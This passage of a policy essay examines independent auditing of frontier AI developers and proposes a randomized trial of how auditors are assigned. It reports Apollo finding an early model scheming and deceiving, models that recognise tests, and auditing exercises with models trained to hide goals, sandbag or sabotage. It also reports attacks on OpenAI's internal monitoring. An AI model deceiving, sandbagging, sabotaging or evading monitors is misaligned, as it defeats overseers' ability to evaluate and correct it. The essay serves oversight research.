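Critics quickly pointed out that none of this matched Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no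 standards existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

### Software that keeps secrets on both sides

Much of the bargaining is about secrets, and software can reduce how much companies have to disclose. OpenMined, a non-profit with philanthropic funding, builds tools that let outsiders analyse information without seeing it. The researcher writes a question as a computer program, the company approves it and runs it on its own data, and the researcher receives only the answer.

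OpenMined used this method to let outside researchers study how LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion recommend content. The project was part of the Christchurch Call, a campaign against terrorist material online. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter helped fund the project.

OpenMined then worked with Anthropic and the British institute on a test in which each side had something to keep private. A tester doesn't want a developer to see its questions about biological weapons, because the developer could train a model to pass, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. OpenMined put the questions and the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither party can read, and released only the scores. The project demonstrated the method and was not a safety assessment of a new model.

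The approach suits a fixed test with a numerical result. It would not have helped much with METR's November study, where Anthropic let METR see the evidence but did not want rivals to read about it. It also can't replace conversations with staff, whom Von Arx values for pointing out what evaluators have missed.

### AVERI's audits and Fathom's verifiers

Two proposals would turn these private agreements into a regular system. Both start from the problem that each company and evaluator now negotiates its own terms. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Testing a model without its surrounding software can also mislead, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

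Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which opened in January 2026 with money from foundations and individual donors. AVERI works on standards for audits and on persuading insurers, investors and governments to insist on them, but doesn't plan to carry out audits itself. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security and internal use of models, and use private information to check the company's public claims.

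AVERI describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is close to today's practice, in which an outsider gets limited access for a limited time. The highest would be strict enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty, as the Soviet Union and the United States eventually relied on seismic stations inside each other's territory.

Fathom, another American non-profit, wants governments to license private "independent verification organisations" to check AI developers. Officials would decide what results they want, such as models that don't help people to make weapons. The licensed organisations would write the technical tests and certify the developers that passed. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers some protection in court.

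California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early bill to let the state approve outside organisations that certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. The legislature did not pass the bill that year, and legislators in other states have since introduced their own bills.

Supporters argue that private specialists can update a test in weeks, whereas a legislature may need years. The legal protection also gives companies a reason to cooperate that an appeal to conscience does not. One objection is that people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to win compensation, even if the checker had missed an obvious fault. Another is that developers could choose the most lenient checker, as factories in Gujarat did.

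Licensing would prevent this only if officials found and removed lenient checkers, which would require them to repeat some of the tests themselves. The British and American institutes have the staff to do this, but few state governments do. Fathom's plan therefore needs more government expertise than it first appears to.

### Illinois and Washington

Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026 by enacting SB 315, the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. As with safety frameworks, legislators acted before they had results from a trial, since METR's staff did not move into Anthropic until October. This time, however, auditors may be able to use trial results before the first Illinois audits are due. Apollo's four-month trial should end in the spring of 2027, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment of OpenAI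 early that year.

The federal government has mostly relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October article in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. A company that knows the government can take its model off the market may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

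In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting that pledge. Anthropic has said it will propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including how to pay for them.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says an independent evaluator should own no shares in the company it examines and should not depend on it for money or operations. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture does not meet that standard, because Anthropic will directly pay Accenture and its AI unit, Faculty, to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. It argues that neither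 exists yet.

AI companies could pay evaluators from a common pool, as in the Gujarat audit reform, without waiting for a government. But that reform also relied on random assignment of auditors and repeat checks of their work, and the AI agreements include neither.

Donors support METR without any direct payment from companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, a large sum for a non-profit that was a small team three years earlier. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation and related work over five years. Donor funding can also be unreliable. At the end of 2024, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for long-term commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending much of their time raising money.

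Donations can also create conflicts of interest, as with Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, while AVERI has accepted some from employees who are not executives. Those employees may want stricter oversight of their employers, but a bank's auditor could not take money from the bank's staff even if they had the same motive.

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money can still depend on them in other ways. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The paper also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of these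 staff members.

METR has admitted that its need for access affects its work. In a trial with several companies in early 2026, it let participants leave without any public announcement, so readers of the published results can't be sure whether a company with worse results dropped out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the trial's design.

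But METR has not been a lenient reviewer. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In October one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of attacking it. These findings don't settle Gyges's objection, because METR could still lose its access over a far more damaging one.

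Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, and a government can combine payment with a legal right of access. But Congress and the president can cut a programme for reasons unrelated to its quality, as they did with USAID's innovation fund. A government is also not neutral if it uses AI in its armed forces and wants its own companies to lead the world. A mix of funding sources may be safer than any single one, provided no company can decide which evaluator gets the money.

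Evaluators also have to earn trust. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A group with deep access to several rival companies is an obvious target for thieves, so the companies' caution about sharing their model designs is at least partly justified.

### Whether outside findings have changed a release

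OpenAI said in 2025 that outside assessments had shaped its release decisions. Its clearest example was gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal could do with it, and asked outsiders to review the experiment. Their advice changed how OpenAI ran the experiment, but the company did not say that the advice changed the model or its release date.

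Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later version, in which it said it had fixed a fault behind the behaviour. Outside tests are meant to lead to fixes like this, but Anthropic was also testing the model itself and might have found and fixed the fault without Apollo.

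Government testers have also prompted fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

There seems to be no published case of a company cancelling a finished model, or delaying one for long, because of an outside evaluator's finding. Such a case might have been kept secret, since the older contracts let companies block publication. Or the evaluators may not yet have found anything serious enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic support the second explanation in the case of catastrophic risk, which METR judged to be low in July 2026. These arrangements will face their hardest test when an evaluator concludes that the risk is high and the company disagrees.

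## What a trial of AI oversight could measure

When a developer and an outside evaluator disagree about how dangerous a model is, neither can cite a trial that measured how often evaluators are right. This is partly because lawmakers have acted hastily, but also because AI oversight lacks most of the conditions that let researchers run trials of letters, housing vouchers and factory audits.

### Why the usual trial is hard to run

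Gujarat's regulator had 473 factories to divide into groups by lottery, but only 20 companies have signed the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks, and a few of them build all the strongest models. With ten developers in each group, a trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 75% to 20% in the share of developers that broke their own rules.

Catastrophes are the most important events, but they are too rare for a trial to measure. A trial of AI oversight might run for years without one in either group, and nobody would learn whether the oversight had helped.

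Models change faster than researchers can study them, so a measure that works on one generation may not work on the next. The Surat emissions trial ran for about a year and a half, after years of preparation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and less than a year later METR was reviewing the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

People often try harder during a trial, as Chinese county leaders did, and an AI model may change its behaviour too. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 might be weaker than they looked because the model could recognise a test, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own searches for bad behaviour. Its researchers also adjust their scenarios to the models they are working on, so a lower rate of bad behaviour in another model may only mean that they have not found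 the scenario that triggers it.

### How many cases a trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives n, the number of cases a trial needs in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected without and with the measure. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the measure has no effect, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

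Suppose that oversight halves the rate of serious incidents, from 2% of model releases to 1%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300 releases per group

Now suppose that a reform of auditing cuts the share of false audit reports from 50% to 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90 reports per group

Most of the difference comes from the size of the gap, which the formula squares. A gap of 20 percentage points is 20 times as large as a gap of one point. If 20 developers each released four models a year, the trial of incidents would take about 58 years. Real catastrophes presumably follow far fewer than 2% of releases, and detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500 releases per group.

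The figure of 90 is a minimum because it applies only if every report is independent. An auditor who misleads readers about one thing will probably mislead them about others. If each audit contains ten claims and the correlation between errors in the same audit is 0.3, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, to about 333 claims per group. That is 34 audits, which is still manageable.

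A trial can therefore test whether audits are accurate, but not whether they prevent disasters.

### Searching for a planted flaw

To score an auditor, someone has to know the right answer. In Gujarat, engineering colleges found it by re-measuring emissions from chimneys that auditors had already tested. AI researchers can instead plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

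Anthropic researchers ran such an exercise in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

The British AI Security Institute made its exercise harder by including harmless models, some with odd habits that might mislead an auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and clearing one of the two that hid ability. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and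 ten models, counting an easier practice round, are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

Anthropic's auditing did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, such as by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher reviewed the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours. The tool's summary and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence got lost among thousands of conversations. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The auditor also does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, and an outside auditor with less practice and access might do worse.

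Exercises with human auditors produce few statistics because auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for a proper sample. Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. One solved the 2025 exercise in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many copies pooled their findings. Another found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read its results.

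Sheshadri and colleagues took this approach furthest. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An AI auditor examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model and 58.0% with the best additional tool. On the models that researchers had trained most effectively to hide their behaviour, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. These scores are generous because the auditor could make ten guesses and every model had something to find. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, the exercise also could not measure false alarms, the problem that defeated the British team. A stronger auditor might do better, though, as this one was among Anthropic's smaller models.

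Success in these exercises ranged from one model in five to all five, depending mostly on how well the flaw was hidden. No single figure can therefore describe how accurate AI audits are, and accidental flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. A trial can still compare two kinds of auditor on the same set of flaws. It would need about 74 audits per group to detect a gap as large as the gap between 35.5% and 58.0%. Nobody seems to have used planted flaws to compare auditors paid by the developer with auditors paid by someone else.

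### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on automated hiring tools offers evidence on how AI audits work once they are compulsory. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain tools to have an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

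*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The students could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer gives the tool's output enough weight in its decisions. One employer may therefore need an audit when another using the same software does not, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered.

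Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding all 116 audits published up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, sometimes for most of them. If all the applicants with missing data had belonged to the group in question, the actual ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%. Some auditors had no real applicants to study and used randomly generated scores.

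The rules left much to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules did not settle how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law does not require an employer to act when an audit shows a disparity.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department in charge. The city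 has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The laws on AI developers avoid one of these weaknesses because they use mainly revenue and the scale of training to define who is covered, but they share others. No one compared employers under the hiring law with similar employers outside it, so nobody knows whether it has reduced discrimination.

A state could use a method like the test calls to study incident reporting at low cost, by sending invented reports through its own system and counting how many reach the right people. To detect a fall in the share of reports lost from 75% to 50%, it would need about 55 test reports under each procedure.

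### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Some questions about evaluation concern a whole market, which researchers cannot randomly assign. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Language models made monthly decisions for six AI developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder over 40 rounds, while 51 groups of customers followed fixed rules.

Dave and colleagues examined whether keeping test questions secret makes scores a better guide to user satisfaction. A developer that knows how a public test is scored can aim for a high score without serving its users any better. For each test, they measured the gap between its scores and the satisfaction of the users it was most relevant to. Moving from public tests to private ones narrowed the gap on ten of 13 tests but widened it on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning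 and legal reasoning.

The clinical reasoning test shows how this can happen. Scores on it depend mainly on knowledge, but the simulated developers had invested more in general reasoning. The private version happened to give general reasoning more weight, so scores rose while users were no better off.

The same three tests got worse in all ten runs with language models making the decisions. In a version where every participant followed fixed rules, 12 of the 13 tests changed in the same direction as in those runs. But Dave and colleagues chose what each test rewards and what customers want, and those choices largely determine the result. When they started with a different set of tests, clinical and legal reasoning no longer got worse in the fixed-rule version. They say that their simulation "predicts no real market" and use it to produce hypotheses.

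They also outline a simulation of audits, in which a developer promises a level of safety spending and a regulator later checks whether it kept the promise and penalizes it if not. They have not run it yet. It could help a regulator choose which penalties to try in a real trial, but it would not show how real companies respond.

### How the three measures compare

Evidence from other fields suggests conditions under which a pilot's effect will persist in a public programme. The table applies those conditions to safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside audits of AI developers. The entries are judgements, and some may change when the first state reports and audits come out.

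| Condition for transfer | Safety frameworks | Incident reporting | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial or complete records support the estimate | No: nobody measured an effect | No: nobody measured an effect | Partly: small blind exercises, and a large trial in factories |
| Government staff ran the pilot | No: companies wrote and applied their own | No: private groups ran the databases | Partly: government institutes test models, but private groups work inside the companies |
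| The pilot sites resemble the places the law covers | Yes: largely the same developers | No: the databases relied on news, and the laws rely on company reports | Partly: only developers that agreed |
| The pilot had no extra money or attention | Yes: company staff do the work in both | Unknown until states publish their first summaries | No: a few experts spend months on one company |
| The government kept the main parts | No: American laws left out the general promise to stop | No: state summaries leave out company names | Unknown until audits begin in Illinois |
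| Nobody competes for something scarce | No: a developer that pauses can fall behind its rivals | Yes | No: few people are qualified to evaluate the strongest models |
| Opponents have already had their say | Yes, and they won cuts | Yes, and they won a narrower definition | Partly: California and New York dropped audits, but Illinois requires them |

Safety frameworks meet three of the seven conditions, but nobody has shown that they have an effect that could transfer. Outside audits are the best candidate for a trial, because researchers can check whether an audit is accurate and Illinois has not yet begun its programme.

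### One feasible trial

The trial would compare auditors whom developers choose and pay with auditors drawn by lot and paid from a common pool, as in the Gujarat reform. The findings should stay useful longer than those from a test of any one model, because they depend on how auditors respond to financial incentives, and that changes more slowly than AI does. The trial could run in five steps.

1. A public agency joins before anyone designs the trial. Illinois is the obvious partner, because its compulsory yearly audits give the trial a routine to fit into and mean that the most reluctant developers can't stay out. The state would first need to confirm that it has the power to assign auditors.

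2. The agency publishes its rule for adoption in advance. It could promise to write the lottery and the common pool into its audit rules if they cut false claims by at least 15 percentage points, and to leave the choice with developers if they don't.

3. The agency divides each developer's audit into four parts, such as tests for weapons risk, security against theft, monitoring of internal use, and incident records. A lottery sends half of the parts to an auditor the developer has chosen. The other half go to auditors drawn from an approved list, who receive a fixed fee whatever they report. A foundation could pay for the pool during the trial.

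4. Auditors answer the same ten factual questions about each part. They might have to say, for instance, whether the developer's monitoring covered every internal use of a model.

5. A second team checks every answer without knowing who chose the auditor. The British or American government institute could supply the staff. The main result is the share of claims that the auditor wrongly passed. In some audits, the agency also slips in a model with a planted flaw or a harmless one, so that it can count false alarms as well as misses.

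With ten developers over two years, this design would produce 80 audits, 40 in each group, with 400 claims per group. That is more than the 333 in the earlier calculation, so the trial could detect a fall in false claims from 50% to 30%. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 13 points only one time in 20, so the rule for adoption should require a slightly larger gap. If auditors were much more honest from the start, or if Illinois covered only five developers, the trial would have to run for longer.

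The published rule matters because evidence submitted without one often changes nothing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and consultations about AI, in which universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied plenty of research. It also cites a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the rule. A foundation that finished its trial and then submitted the results could get the same response.

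Developers could reasonably object that an auditor drawn by lot might also work for a rival, so they should be able to exclude auditors for a stated conflict of interest before the draw. Keeping the same assignments for both years would give new auditors time to learn how the company works. Developers might also cooperate less with auditors they had not chosen. The trial would rightly count any resulting loss of accuracy as part of the effect, because the same loss would occur if the state adopted the lottery.

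The shortage of evaluators is a more serious problem. If only three or four organisations qualify for the approved list, the lottery will often pick one that the developer would have chosen anyway, and the two groups will look alike. The agency could widen the list by letting generalist audit firms hire technical specialists, and then test how well each firm finds planted flaws to decide which ones qualify.

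More accurate reports will not make models safer unless somebody acts on them, as Gujarat's regulator did with its dirtiest plants. The trial should also record how many confirmed faults each developer fixes within 90 days. The agency should keep the lottery records after the trial ends, as HUD did with Moving to Opportunity, whose main economic benefit took almost twenty years to appear. Researchers could then check whether the parts of each company with independently assigned auditors had fewer incidents, although there may never be enough incidents to tell.
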